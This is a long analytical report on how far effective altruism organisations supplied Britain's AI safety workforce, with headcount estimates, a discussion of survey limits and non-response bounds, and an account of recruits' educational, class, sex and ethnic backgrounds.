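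Employers attribute the shortage to a lack of supervisors. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so even organisations with money to hire choose people who need little help. AI tools make this worse, because juniors often accept bad code from a model that experienced engineers would notice. The employers also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. MATS describes these findings as impressions, not measurements, and it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter.

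Accounts of what employers want differ in emphasis. The managers in BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could lead work on their own from the start, but did not insist on years in AI safety. A record in engineering, government or communications could be enough. The 38 leaders of AI safety organisations in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* mentioned BlueDot's courses most often as a way to prepare, ahead of MATS, GovAI and ERA. According to 80,000 Hours' *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, several thought that talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, might need only a BlueDot course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI for jobs outside technical research.

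This favours career changers over new graduates. A civil servant with three years in a technology department could take a 30-hour evening course and apply for a policy job. A 21-year-old with the same interest in AI has no such experience and would probably need a fellowship first.

Fellowships help partly because they let researchers see how someone works. According to MATS's interviews, employers give most weight to a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they know, ahead of qualifications and even publications. This favours people who already know others in the field, whether they met at an effective altruism retreat or over lunch at LISA. Some employers suggested that mentors should assess every fellow on a standard form, covering qualities such as independence, speed and research judgement. That would help newcomers whose mentors are not friends of the person hiring.

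## How much of Britain's AI safety workforce came this way

The share of Britain's AI safety workers who came through effective altruism depends on the definition used. The count could include people who call themselves effective altruists, or everyone who has worked for, taken a course with, or received a grant or careers call from an organisation that the movement founded or funds. It could also be limited to people who would be doing other work if the movement had never existed.

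The same person can count on one measure and not on another. Neel Nanda had a call with 80,000 Hours and an internship at the Future of Humanity Institute, so he passed through the movement's organisations, but he might have entered the field without them a year or two later. Jess Whittlestone counts as having passed through because Open Philanthropy funds her employer, CLTR, but she was publishing on AI policy before she joined, and the funding doesn't show whether she needed the movement to find the work. A researcher who identifies as an effective altruist may have got the job through a doctorate and an ordinary application.

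Nobody appears to have asked a representative sample of AI safety staff in Britain any of these questions. The alternative is to estimate how many people work in the field, see what surveys of other groups can add, and work out how much the answers could vary.

### Counting the workforce

Britain has no official count of its AI safety workers. The most detailed public estimates, from September 2025, are worldwide figures of about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. They are based on organisations' websites and on guesses about how much of each team's work concerns AI safety.

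About 286 of these people work for employers with a clear British base. The low and high figures below allow for the errors that can be checked.

| Type of employer | September 2025 estimate | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | 75 | 100 | 150 |
| Company safety teams in London | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| Technical non-profits and start-ups | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Policy organisations | 83 | 70 | 85 |
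| University research groups | 43 | 10 | 60 |
| Total | 286 | 245 | 485 |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the largest single employer, and even its size is uncertain. The outside estimate gives it 50 technical and 25 policy staff. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished by the Indian Express, gives roughly 100 employees in all. The newspaper may have mistaken the technical figure for the total, or AISI may count people on part-time or temporary contracts. The high figure assumes 50 staff outside the technical teams.

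Company staff are even harder to count. The 40 people are all at Google DeepMind, 30 of them in technical roles, but not all are in London. The low figure is based on half of them being there. The high figure allows for any DeepMind safety staff the estimate missed, and for safety staff at the London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, for which there seem to be no separate figures.

The technical non-profits and start-ups are Apollo Research (19 people), the London company Conjecture (10), the London Initiative for Safe AI and its programmes (10), and two small groups, Geodesic and Aligned AI, with six between them. The high figure doubles the total because AISI claims twice as many technical staff as the outside estimate, and a member of an American research centre objected that the centre had about 18 people, not 10.

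In policy, the errors are in the opposite direction, because broad institutes also do a lot of work outside AI safety. GovAI has 40 of the 83 people. The rest work at the Ada Lovelace Institute (15), which studies how data and AI affect society, the campaign group ControlAI (10), Forethought (8), CLTR (5) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (5). The low figure includes only a quarter of the staff at the Ada Lovelace Institute and at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where someone on the staff guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people did relevant work. It excludes a Cambridge research group of 15, whose members may have moved on.

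The count misses some people, including officials who work on AI elsewhere in government, independent researchers living on grants, and academics who make AI systems more reliable without calling it AI safety. Others could be counted twice. Apollo's staff have worked in the same building as the London Initiative for Safe AI, and GovAI puts its fellows on the payroll for three months at a time, so a count taken during a fellowship could include them. The worldwide technical total includes one research organisation twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

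A range of 245 to 485 is wide, but it turns out to matter less than what one assumes about the people inside it.

### What the surveys asked, and whom

Open Philanthropy ran the most thorough survey of how people reached this kind of work. Between September and November 2020, it invited 242 people and received 217 replies, a response rate of nearly 90%, which very few surveys of busy professionals achieve. It offered each person $200, or an equal donation, to complete a form that probably took about three hours.

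Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite to the survey, with help from advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity. It looked for people with promising careers who worked, or wanted to work, on the long-term future. They also had to be familiar enough with effective altruist ideas, or close enough to someone in the community, not to find a long personal questionnaire from Open Philanthropy strange. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. An engineer who had joined a safety team through an ordinary job advertisement and had never heard of the movement would have had little chance of being invited.

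The survey therefore cannot measure the movement's share of the workforce, but it shows how much credit people close to the movement give it.

Open Philanthropy first asked respondents an open question about what in their lives had most increased the good they expected to do. They then picked about four factors each, 867 in all. Between 45% and 50% of these clearly concerned effective altruism or related ideas. The others ranged from medical school to a supportive family. So even people selected for their closeness to the movement attributed about half of what mattered most to something else.

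That figure measures the movement's share of the credit, not the share of people who came through it. Someone who lists two effective altruist organisations, a parent and a doctorate gives the movement 50% of the credit but still counts as having come through it. If all 217 had answered that way, the movement would have half of the credit despite having had contact with every one of them.

The wording of the questions also changed the results. When people answered freely, local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When they rated a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places, the groups fell to fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. Open Philanthropy came first or second when it was on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when people had to think of it unaided. It suggested that readers mostly ignore its score, because it was asking the questions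 and the replies were not anonymous. In a sample of 50 replies, about a fifth of people ranked a top influence from the list above one they had earlier named unprompted. A survey of British staff that opened by asking "Did 80,000 Hours help you?" would probably get a higher figure than one that asked how they found the job.

Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, thought that most of the influences in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018, and warned that it was mainly about success stories. The survey therefore provides little evidence about people who considered the work and gave up, and none about anyone who entered the British field after AISI began.

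#### The 2024 EA Survey

The EA Survey is open to the whole effective altruism movement. 80,000 Hours reports that 59% of respondents in 2024 named the organisation as important for getting involved, more than named anything else. 34% named 80,000 Hours when asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, and only personal connections ranked higher.

These are impressive figures for one organisation, but they are percentages of people in the movement. The share of Britain's AI safety field that would name 80,000 Hours also depends on how many people in the field belong to the movement. Suppose the field has 370 people, and 59% of those in the movement would name 80,000 Hours, the same as in the movement overall. If 50 belong to the movement, about 30 people, or 8% of the field, would name it. If 200 belong, the number is 118, or 32%.

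Getting involved in effective altruism is also different from going into AI safety. In the late 2022 survey, about one in eight of those who gave global poverty the highest priority had come to the movement through 80,000 Hours.

#### Researchers and former trainees

Surveys of alignment researchers target the right population but have trouble reaching it. The organisers of one survey gave $40 to a "high-impact" charity for each completed form. About 80% of the researchers who answered had funding for their work, and about three-quarters had done it for more than a year, so they were not mostly beginners, although one person who abandoned the form halfway had suspected that it would attract junior people with time to spare. The donation may have caused a different bias, because it is more attractive to people who already like effective altruism.

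The sample is hardly usable for Britain. Respondents willing to name their employers listed about two dozen, including the Future of Humanity Institute but not AISI or Google DeepMind.

Training programmes such as LASR Labs and GovAI follow their own former participants, but their success rates do not show what share of AISI's staff came through such programmes. Calculating that share requires the number of alumni at AISI, which the programmes do not publish. Adding up the programmes' successes would count some people more than once, because someone who takes a BlueDot course, then ARENA, then a LASR fellowship before getting a job is a success for all three.

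There is also a voluntary census of people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Its organisers now collect answers through 80,000 Hours' website, so it is most likely to miss people who have never used 80,000 Hours.

#### Looking for a British subset

The closest measure of a British subset in these surveys is where people studied. Open Philanthropy reports that about 8% of its respondents had been undergraduates at Oxford and another 8% at Cambridge, which is about 35 people in total. Some of them will have left for California, and others worked on biosecurity or on building the effective altruism movement. The count also excludes people who studied elsewhere and later moved to London.

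If all 35 worked on AI safety in Britain today, they would still be only 7% to 14% of the field.

### How much non-response could matter

Suppose someone did send a questionnaire to everyone in British AI safety. Call the fraction who reply *r*, and the share of those people who took the route *s*. Nobody knows the share among those who did not reply, so call it *t*. Then:

True share = *rs* + (1 − *r*)*t*

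The true share is lowest, at *rs*, if none of the non-respondents took the route (*t* = 0), and highest, at *rs* + (1 − *r*), if all of them did (*t* = 1). If 40% reply and 60% of those took the route, the true share is somewhere between 24% and 84%.

The gap between the two extremes is always 1 − *r*, whatever the respondents say, so asking better questions doesn't narrow it. With the same 60% among respondents, a 70% response rate gives a range of 42% to 72%, and a 90% response rate gives 54% to 64%.

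These extremes are unlikely in practice, and a reasonable assumption about *t* narrows the range. Open Philanthropy expected that people more involved in the community would be likelier to fill in its form. The same would probably happen in Britain, especially if a movement organisation sent the questionnaire, so the share among non-respondents should be lower than among respondents. If it is at least half as high, and the response rate is 40%, the true share would lie between 42% and 60%. This range depends partly on the assumption.

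The EA Survey faces the same difficulty. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* states that it is not known how far each group under-responds, and that the best analysts may be able to do is see how much the results change under different assumptions.

The survey's high response rate limits the error only for the 242 people Open Philanthropy invited, among whom missing replies could move any result by about ten percentage points at most. Anyone in the British workforce who was never invited is in effect a non-respondent. Even on the generous count of 35 people, the response rate for that workforce would be 14% or less, and the range of possible results would cover nearly every answer.

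### Other routes into the field

Any estimate has to allow for people who came by other routes, as the varied backgrounds of AISI's leaders show. Adam Beaumont, who served as interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team.

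Leung's career also shows why the routes are hard to separate. AISI's website accurately presents her as a recruit from industry. But she also co-wrote *Future Proof*, so a researcher working from its author list might, just as accurately, count her as a recruit from effective altruism.

A doctorate in machine learning is probably the most important alternative for technical work. It teaches people to design experiments and gives employers a way to judge them, and universities were training such people long before the movement took an interest. But the two routes overlap. In the 2020 survey, 39% of respondents held a doctorate or were working towards one, and the same was true of 12 of the 26 people who finished ARENA's summer course. Some students choose AI safety first and then take a doctorate because 80,000 Hours recommended it. Others, whose CVs look similar, are already writing a thesis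 on neural networks when a supervisor suggests safety or they see a vacancy.

Companies also recruit directly, and a job can change what someone cares about. OpenAI scored well in the 2020 survey when Open Philanthropy gave more weight to careers it thought especially valuable, largely because OpenAI staff said that working there had increased their impact. Some of them may have joined just because they got a good offer. The Indian Express profiled Xander Davies, a 25-year-old computer scientist from Harvard who chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco and leads a team that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. The short profile does not establish whether a student group, a course or the work itself brought him there.

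The civil service and the intelligence agencies are a more important source of staff for AISI than for the rest of the field. AISI says its policy, operations and strategy staff have come from Downing Street, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. An official can move to AISI as to any other government post. This route hardly existed in AI safety before 2023, and people in the effective altruism movement could easily overlook it, because officials who take it have no reason to apply for a fellowship or post on the EA Forum.

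Online rationalist forums are the most difficult case. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning and have discussed the dangers of AI for many years, mainly on LessWrong. In the 2020 survey, the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays formed much of that community, ranked among the top ten influences on many measures. LessWrong did well on some and worse on others.

Open Philanthropy counted much of this as "EA-adjacent" and included it in its 45% to 50%. That makes sense for a funder that supports both communities, but less so for a question about Oxford's organisations. A teenager in Leeds can read LessWrong, study computer science and join DeepMind without going through Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours. Anyone measuring how far effective altruism shaped the field would need to count the forums separately, then find out how many of their readers also used the movement's courses,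 grants or careers advice, as many probably did.

### An estimate by type of employer

The evidence is not good enough to measure the share for any of the three questions, but it is enough for a calculation that shows which assumptions matter. The headcounts below are rounded midpoints of the earlier ranges, and the percentages are assumptions because no employer publishes them.

| Type of employer | People | Call themselves effective altruists | Have passed through a movement organisation | Would not be in the field without the movement |
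|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 125 | 5–25% | 20–60% | 2–30% |
| Company safety teams | 60 | 5–25% | 20–60% | 2–30% |
| Technical non-profits and start-ups | 70 | 20–50% | 50–100% | 5–50% |
| Policy organisations | 80 | 20–50% | 70–90% | 7–45% |
| University research groups | 35 | 5–25% | 20–60% | 2–30% |
| Whole field | 370 | 11–35% | 36–74% | 4–37% |

Each total comes from multiplying the share at each type of employer by its headcount, adding the results, and dividing by 370. At AISI, for example, the low assumption is that 20% of 125 people, or 25, have passed through one of the movement's organisations. Across the field, the low assumptions give 135 people and the high ones give 274.

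The firmest of these assumptions concerns policy organisations. GovAI, CLTR, Forethought and the Center on Long-Term Risk all have ties to the movement and account for 58 of the 83 policy staff in the September 2025 estimates, or 70%. Everyone who works at these four counts as having passed through because of their job. The 90% figure is based on the assumption that about two-thirds of the remaining staff have at some point taken a course, a grant or a careers call.

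The figures for AISI are much less certain. GovAI, LASR Labs, Pivotal and BlueDot all say that former participants work there, so a share near zero is implausible. The upper figure of 60% is conceivable only because the definition includes anyone who has taken a free online course or had one conversation with an adviser. If short courses and calls did not count, and the upper figure for AISI, companies and universities fell to 30%, the top of the range for the whole field would drop from 74% to 56%.

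The size of the workforce hardly matters by comparison. With the low headcounts, which total 245, between 40% and 76% of people came by this route; with the high ones, which total 485, the range is 34% to 73%. Doubling the workforce changes either end of the range by at most six percentage points. A small research budget would therefore be better spent on asking a hundred people at AISI and DeepMind how they got there than on compiling a better list of organisations.

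The figures for people who call themselves effective altruists are the least reliable in the table. They are based only on the assumptions that the label is more common at organisations near the movement and that most people avoid it even there. The true number is hard to establish because some people call themselves "EA-adjacent", and the same person may accept the effective altruist label on an anonymous form but refuse it in front of a minister.

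#### Who would be doing something else

The final column is calculated by assuming that between 10% and 50% of the people who have passed through a movement organisation would otherwise be outside the field. The low figure comes from the Cambridge AI safety course, whose participants in 2021 said on average that it had made them 10% more likely to pursue a career in the field. The high figure is based on Ajeya Cotra's halving of the impact that 80,000 Hours had claimed for its plan changes. Neither figure quite measures the share of people who would otherwise be outside the field. The Cambridge figure is for one course, and someone who encountered the movement five times might have been influenced much more.

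Still, the calculation is a useful test of the claim that most of the British field exists because of effective altruism. Even if 74% of people have passed through, more than two-thirds of them would have to owe their careers to the movement to make up half the field. That looks unlikely, because most participants in the Cambridge course had read about AI safety before they applied, and ARENA's six confirmed jobs all came from offers that predated the programme. The courses and fellowships seem to have helped many of these people enter the field sooner, better trained or better connected, while a smaller number would be doing something else without them.

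The calculation can fairly be criticised for taking the jobs as given, because the movement also paid for many of them. GovAI and the London training programmes depend heavily on Coefficient Giving and similar donors. Without that money, an able graduate who had found AI safety unaided might have found nobody to hire them. Including the effect of this funding would make the movement's share higher than in the table, especially in policy.

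The opposite adjustment applies at AISI and the companies. They have their own money, and if a recruit had gone into finance instead, they would usually have hired the next person on the list. In those cases the movement changed who has the job, and perhaps how well they do it, but not the size of the workforce. So the same 37% could mean many extra jobs at a place like GovAI and almost none at DeepMind.

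### From 2022 to the latest count

Outside estimates put about 300 people worldwide in technical AI safety and 100 in other AI safety work in 2022, rising to about 600 and 500 in 2025. Part of the increase comes from a more thorough search for organisations, but the increase in policy work also reflects new public bodies, including the European AI Office, which has about 50 of the 500.

The British field changed even more. AISI, Apollo Research, ControlAI, Geodesic and the London Initiative for Safe AI all began in 2023 or later. They employ 58% of today's British field on the low headcounts and 47% on the high ones, so roughly half the people in it work for organisations that did not exist when Open Philanthropy ran its survey or when FTX collapsed.

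There is no British headcount for 2022 to compare with today's. I would estimate it roughly by counting the current staff of employers that already existed then, and adding the ten or so at the Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Among companies, I would count only DeepMind's 40.

| | 2022, reconstructed | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| People in the field | 175 | 370 |
| Passed through a movement organisation | 84–138 | 135–274 |
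| Share of the field | 48–79% | 36–74% |

On the same assumptions about each type of employer, more people have now come through the movement's organisations than in 2022, but their share of the field has probably fallen. The probable fall is mostly due to AISI, which grew from nothing to a third of the field and is assumed to recruit more widely than the non-profits. If instead 60% of AISI's staff came through the movement's organisations, the share may not have fallen. The reconstruction also overstates the size of the field in 2022, because GovAI in particular was much smaller then.

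"Passed through" also covers different experiences in the two years. In 2022 it often meant working at an Oxford institute or spending years in a student group. It now includes thousands of people who have taken a BlueDot course, most of whom had far less contact with effective altruism. A steady share could therefore hide a decline in the movement's influence on these people.

AISI may soon grow again. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, the government announced in October 2026 that it would invest another £120 million in the institute. This is nearly twice the £66 million a year that AISI gives as its funding, but it is hard to estimate how many jobs it would create. With 125 staff, £66 million is more than £500,000 per person, so much of the money must go on things other than salaries. If AISI doubled to 250 people and kept hiring from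 the same places, the share of the British field that had passed through a movement organisation would fall only a little further, to between 32% and 71%.

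## Social and educational background of the people recruited

No published figures appear to cover the university background, schooling and class, sex or ethnicity of the 370 or so people who work on AI safety in Britain. The nearest evidence comes from worldwide surveys of effective altruists and from a few training programmes, some of them in London. Each characteristic needs a separate answer because a single recruit can make the field more diverse in some ways and less in others. For example, a woman who goes from a comprehensive school to Cambridge and then into AI safety raises the field's share of Oxford and Cambridge graduates but lowers its shares of men and privately educated people.

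### Universities

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* collected 2,166 valid responses, and 8.7% of respondents had attended Oxford or Cambridge. In the 2024 survey, which had 2,078 respondents, Oxford was the most commonly named university (4.7%), ahead of Cambridge (3.5%) and Harvard (2.4%). The Oxford and Cambridge figures total 8.2%, close to the 2020 share, but respondents could list up to five universities, and it is unclear whether the percentages are of respondents or of universities listed. Almost 30% of respondents had attended a university in the world's top 25.

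Of the 217 people in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 44% had been undergraduates at one. About 15% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey had been undergraduates at the same universities. Open Philanthropy invited people with promising careers, so it may have found more able people than the open EA Survey did, or its advisers may have known more people from these universities.

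Undergraduate figures are the better guide to background, because some people probably took a graduate degree at Oxford to be near its research institutes.

### How the comparison group changes the answer

A representation ratio is the share of recruits with some characteristic divided by the share of a comparison group with it. A ratio above 1 means the characteristic is more common among recruits.

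The baselines come from the Sutton Trust, a social mobility charity, whose *Elitist Britain 2025* examines who holds the country's top jobs. Less than 1% of the population went to Oxbridge, and 40% of working-age people have a degree, so Oxbridge graduates are at most 2.5% of all graduates. Among the directors and heads of research of British think tanks, 37% went to Oxbridge. Think tanks are a natural comparison for AI policy organisations because CLTR is itself a think tank.

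| Oxbridge share of recruits | Ratio to all British graduates (2.5%) | Ratio to think-tank leaders (37%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7% (EA Survey, 2020, worldwide) | 3.5 | 0.24 |
| 16% (Open Philanthropy, 2020, worldwide, undergraduates only) | 6.4 | 0.43 |
| 30% (assumed, for Britain) | 12 | 0.81 |

The two worldwide shares are probably too low for Britain, because many respondents grew up in countries where few people apply to Oxbridge. The third row is an assumed figure, included to show the effect of a much higher share.

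If between 2.5% and 37% of people in the field went to Oxbridge, or about 9 to 137 people in a field of 370, Oxbridge graduates are over-represented compared with British graduates as a whole but under-represented compared with think-tank leaders. The field could therefore be both elitist and more open than the rest of Westminster.

All graduates are the right comparison for judging whether a Hull graduate is as likely to enter the field as an Oxford graduate. Think-tank leaders are more useful for judging whether AI safety draws on an unusually narrow range of backgrounds for policy work, though they are older and more senior than most recruits. For technical staff, the fairest comparison would be with machine learning researchers working on other topics.

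### Schooling and class

Nobody appears to have published the share of British AI safety staff who went to private schools. 80,000 Hours broke down respondents to one of its user surveys by gender, age, ethnicity and highest level of education, but a person's level of education is weak evidence of their family background.

The national figures are much more complete. According to the Sutton Trust, 7% of the population went to a private school, compared with 25% of think-tank leaders, 34% of the chief executives of the best-known charities and 53% of diplomats.

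University figures allow a rough estimate of how many British AI safety recruits went to private schools. In 2024, 66.2% of Oxford's British undergraduates and 71% of Cambridge's came from state schools, compared with 88% of A-level students. About 31% of British Oxbridge students had therefore attended private schools, compared with 12% of A-level students. If 30% of British recruits went to Oxbridge, and the rest attended private schools at the same rate as A-level students, about 18% of all British recruits would have been to private schools. That is two and a half times the national figure and about 0.7 times the figure for think-tank leaders. The estimate depends on the assumed Oxbridge share of 30%.

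Private schooling is a reasonable proxy for family income. The Sutton Trust reports that 74% of private pupils in Year 11 come from the top quarter of household incomes, and that full bursaries cover only 1% of places. But the best comprehensives also take a disproportionate share of well-off children, so a low share of privately educated recruits would not prove that the field was open to everyone.

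The only direct evidence on class in the movement seems to come from the 2020 EA Survey, which included a question on whether respondents were in the first generation of their family to attend university. Rethink Priorities found that 17.2% were. The figure was 20.5% for respondents living in Britain and 11.5% for those living in America. In 2011–12, 33% of American students had parents who had not been to college, so first-generation students were about 35% as common among the American respondents as among American students generally. The ratio may be higher if the comparison is with more recent students, because the share who are first-generation has been falling. Rethink Priorities gives no equivalent baseline for Britain, and some respondents living there had studied elsewhere.

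Few survey respondents also said that money or job insecurity had often or always been a major worry in their childhood. The survey did not use a standard question, so the result cannot be compared with a national figure, and the answers partly depend on how much people tend to worry.

### Sex and ethnicity

Women are a minority at every stage with published figures. The programme figures cover ARENA's engineering course and the MATS research fellowship. The MATS figures are worldwide and come from its unsigned analysis *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026).

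| Group | Women |
|---|---|
| EA Survey, 2020 | 429 of 1,621 (26%) |
| EA Survey, 2022 | 950 of 3,245 (29%) |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 504 of 1,916 (26%) |
| ARENA, sixth round | 6 of 27 (22%) |
| ARENA, January–February 2026 | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 430 of 1,373 (31%) |

ARENA's rounds are so small that three or four people account for most of the change from one round to the next. The MATS figures are more informative because they separate applying from getting in. Over four rounds, 194 of 2,376 men (8.2%) and 77 of 989 women (7.8%) met the mentors' standard. If women had met it at the men's rate, there would have been about four more of them. The shortage of women at MATS therefore arises almost entirely because fewer women apply. The figures leave out applicants who didn't finish the form or didn't give their gender.

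The share of women may also differ between kinds of work. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were more likely to pursue research or earning to give, and women were more likely to work in communications or to build organisations or communities. A technical course like ARENA could therefore have a smaller share of women than the field as a whole.

In the 2024 survey, 75% of respondents identified as white, 10.3% as Asian and 4.9% as belonging to more than one group. The published series shows the white share falling from 83.4% in 2018. But it gives 81.5% for 2020, whereas Rethink Priorities originally reported that 75.9% of that year's sample had selected only "white". The analysts seem to have used different methods for the two figures when counting people who ticked several boxes, and the fall is real only if they counted them the same way throughout the series.

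These percentages are hard to apply to Britain. In an earlier survey, respondents in most European countries were overwhelmingly white, so the British part of the movement may be less diverse than the movement as a whole. The MATS analysis adds little, since most ethnic groups were small and one round had many missing answers.

### What narrows the intake

*How many people have heard of effective altruism*, which appears to describe an American sample, reports that 11.7% of people with a graduate degree had heard of the movement, compared with 9.2% of college graduates and 3.7% of those who left education after high school. The Centre for Effective Altruism favoured universities with influential graduates, so the organisers it supported worked among students who were already more likely than most young people to know of the movement.

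Later steps in the route rely on people already in touch with the field. ARENA advertises only through "relatively narrow channels" because it wants applicants who know something about AI safety. This saves time on unsuitable applications but misses good programmers who have never come across those channels. Applications rose from about 280 to 571 over three rounds, so ARENA has little need to advertise more widely to fill its places.

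Money matters too. Charlotte Pickles, a butcher's daughter who went from a comprehensive to Oxford, told the Sutton Trust that she worked in a shop after graduating to save for an unpaid internship at a London think tank. She stayed for nearly four years and became its director of policy. Someone with debts or a family to support might not have been able to afford the first few months.

The main AI safety fellowships pay their participants, which makes them more accessible to people who can't afford to work unpaid. MATS paid a stipend of $4,800 a month in summer 2023. When it surveyed former participants, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS might therefore have lost up to 70% of them if it had not paid one, and those who remained would probably have had savings or help from their parents.

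Someone who leaves a permanent job for a five-week course, even one with a stipend, still has to pay rent afterwards while applying for posts. Even the six people on ARENA's summer course who already had jobs lined up could wait up to four months to start.

ARENA houses its participants in London, so they don't have to pay for accommodation there during the course. Other programmes are easier to join for people who already live nearby. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* in person and expects almost all applicants to live in Cambridge or London. It may pay the fare for Londoners who could not otherwise come, but a student in Cardiff would also need somewhere to stay.

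Selection can then favour people with relevant early experience. For its main research track in summer 2026, MATS gave research skills half the total score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. It multiplied the research score by 1 for experience directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 for work in a neighbouring area and 0.6 for anything more distant. If two applicants each score 8 out of 10 for research, the one with directly relevant experience gets 4 points towards the total and the one from a distant field gets 2.4. To make up the difference through technical skills alone, the second applicant needs a technical score 4.6 points higher.

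Rewarding relevant research experience is reasonable because fellows have only a few months to produce something, but a 22-year-old usually has that experience because a nearby supervisor or student group offered it. ARENA sets applicants a coding test before interviewing them, which gives those from little-known universities a better chance to show their ability.

Research on other employers suggests that interviews and offers also deserve scrutiny. The Sutton Trust cites research on law, accountancy and the public sector in which working-class graduates were 32% less likely to get an offer than applicants from professional families. Nobody has shown a similar gap at AI safety employers, and the MATS figures on sex illustrate that fairly even selection can still result in an unbalanced field.

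### The argument over elite universities

In Open Philanthropy's survey, 7% of respondents came from MIT, which had about 4,500 undergraduates, and 8% came from Oxford, which had about 12,000, so an MIT undergraduate was roughly twice as likely to end up in the survey. An organisation that can pay only a few student organisers may therefore recruit more people per hour of their work at a university like MIT. But student groups were already active at several of the universities respondents came from, and the survey includes people they recruited, so the difference may partly reflect earlier organising.

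Technical skill is also scarce, and these universities have strong mathematics and computing departments. Of Open Philanthropy's respondents, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 61% had attended a top-15 university. When Open Philanthropy gave more weight to the careers it considered most valuable, the share with technical degrees rose to 75%, while the share from top-15 universities hardly changed. All the respondents had already been through a selection that could hide an advantage from their university, but the result is still a reason to look for strong technical departments rather than follow a fixed list of prestigious universities.

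Access to power is a better argument for recruiting at Oxbridge in particular. The Sutton Trust found that 66% of permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, had studied there, as had 39% of the 2025 cabinet. A student group at Oxford is therefore likely to meet some future officials. Yet only 21% of people across all the top jobs in the study had been to Oxbridge, so an organiser seeking influence in Britain who recruited only there would miss most of its leaders. Of the people in these jobs, 16% had gone from a comprehensive to a university outside the Russell Group, an association of selective research universities, slightly more than the 15% who had gone from a private school to Oxbridge.

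The strongest objection to recruiting only at elite universities is that it misses equally qualified people elsewhere. According to the Sutton Trust, students from poorer families are less likely to attend elite universities even when they have the grades. Recruiters also have many students left to reach at elite universities. *How many people have heard of effective altruism* found that only 7.9% of students at top-50 universities had heard of it on a generous test, and 4.1% on a strict one.

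One response is to send organisers to more places. A commenter on *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA* preferred more mass media coverage, arguing that curious people who keep seeing the term will eventually look it up. Press coverage reaches students at every university, but the FTX collapse showed that a movement cannot control what the press covers.

There is weaker evidence that recruiting from a narrow range of backgrounds narrows an organisation's thinking. In a survey reported by the Sutton Trust, 54% of charity and think-tank staff thought their organisations would have different influencing priorities if they employed more working-class people. These are opinions from staff at organisations that work on very different subjects. An AI policy team whose members had more relatives working in call centres might give more attention to job losses, or it might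 reach the same conclusions about catastrophic risks. Recruiting from more universities would not necessarily widen the range of political views either. In the 2024 EA Survey, 70% of respondents leaned left and 4.5% leaned right.

Public legitimacy could matter more as AI policy becomes more demanding, because restrictions that raise prices or eliminate jobs need support from people who have never met anyone in the field. In 2024 polling by the Sutton Trust, only 28% of people thought politicians came from all walks of life. But fewer than 4% of people can name a think tank, so most of the public probably has no view yet on who works at GovAI.

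The case for concentrating recruitment was strongest when a few paid organisers had to recruit in person, and it has weakened since courses moved online. The 2022 Cambridge AI safety course cost £440 per student, and a video call to a student in Sunderland costs no more than one to a student in Cambridge.

### Attempts to widen entry

Online courses have removed the need to live near a student group, but free places and open applications do not by themselves change who applies. The average age at which people first get involved in effective altruism has risen from about 25 in older cohorts to about 28 in recent ones, which suggests that the movement now reaches more people after university. It could also mean that older recruits tend to leave within a few years, so the people from earlier cohorts who still answer surveys are mostly those who joined young.

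Part-time teaching could help people who can't leave a job. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes a course that teaches ARENA's material on Saturdays. Participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes during an ordinary week. They put their chance of finishing the material alone at 41.8% on average, and 9 of the 19 who answered put it at 30% or less. The weekly meetings evidently helped them persist. But well-paid engineers may also have Saturdays free, so the timetable doesn't guarantee a broader social mix.

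School programmes reach people before universities select them. Pickles said a Sutton Trust summer school had made Oxford seem like somewhere she could go. Leaf, the Oxford summer school for sixth-formers, could do the same for AI safety, but its effect on who enters the field depends heavily on whom it admits. If most of its pupils were already heading for Oxbridge, it would recruit the same people earlier.

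Groups at other universities will broaden the field only if their members go on to get fellowships and jobs in it. Programmes could check this by publishing the number of applications and offers for each university.

The clearest measured change is in the share of applicants who were women, which rose from 24% in the earliest of the four MATS rounds to 31% in summer 2026, increasing each round. The MATS analysis could not establish whether the programme's own efforts or a change in the wider pool caused the increase.

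Class is harder to track because few programmes publish anything about it. The Sutton Trust recommends that employers ask people what job their parents did when they were 14. If ARENA, GovAI and AISI asked all their applicants this, they could see whether working-class people were not applying or were being turned down.
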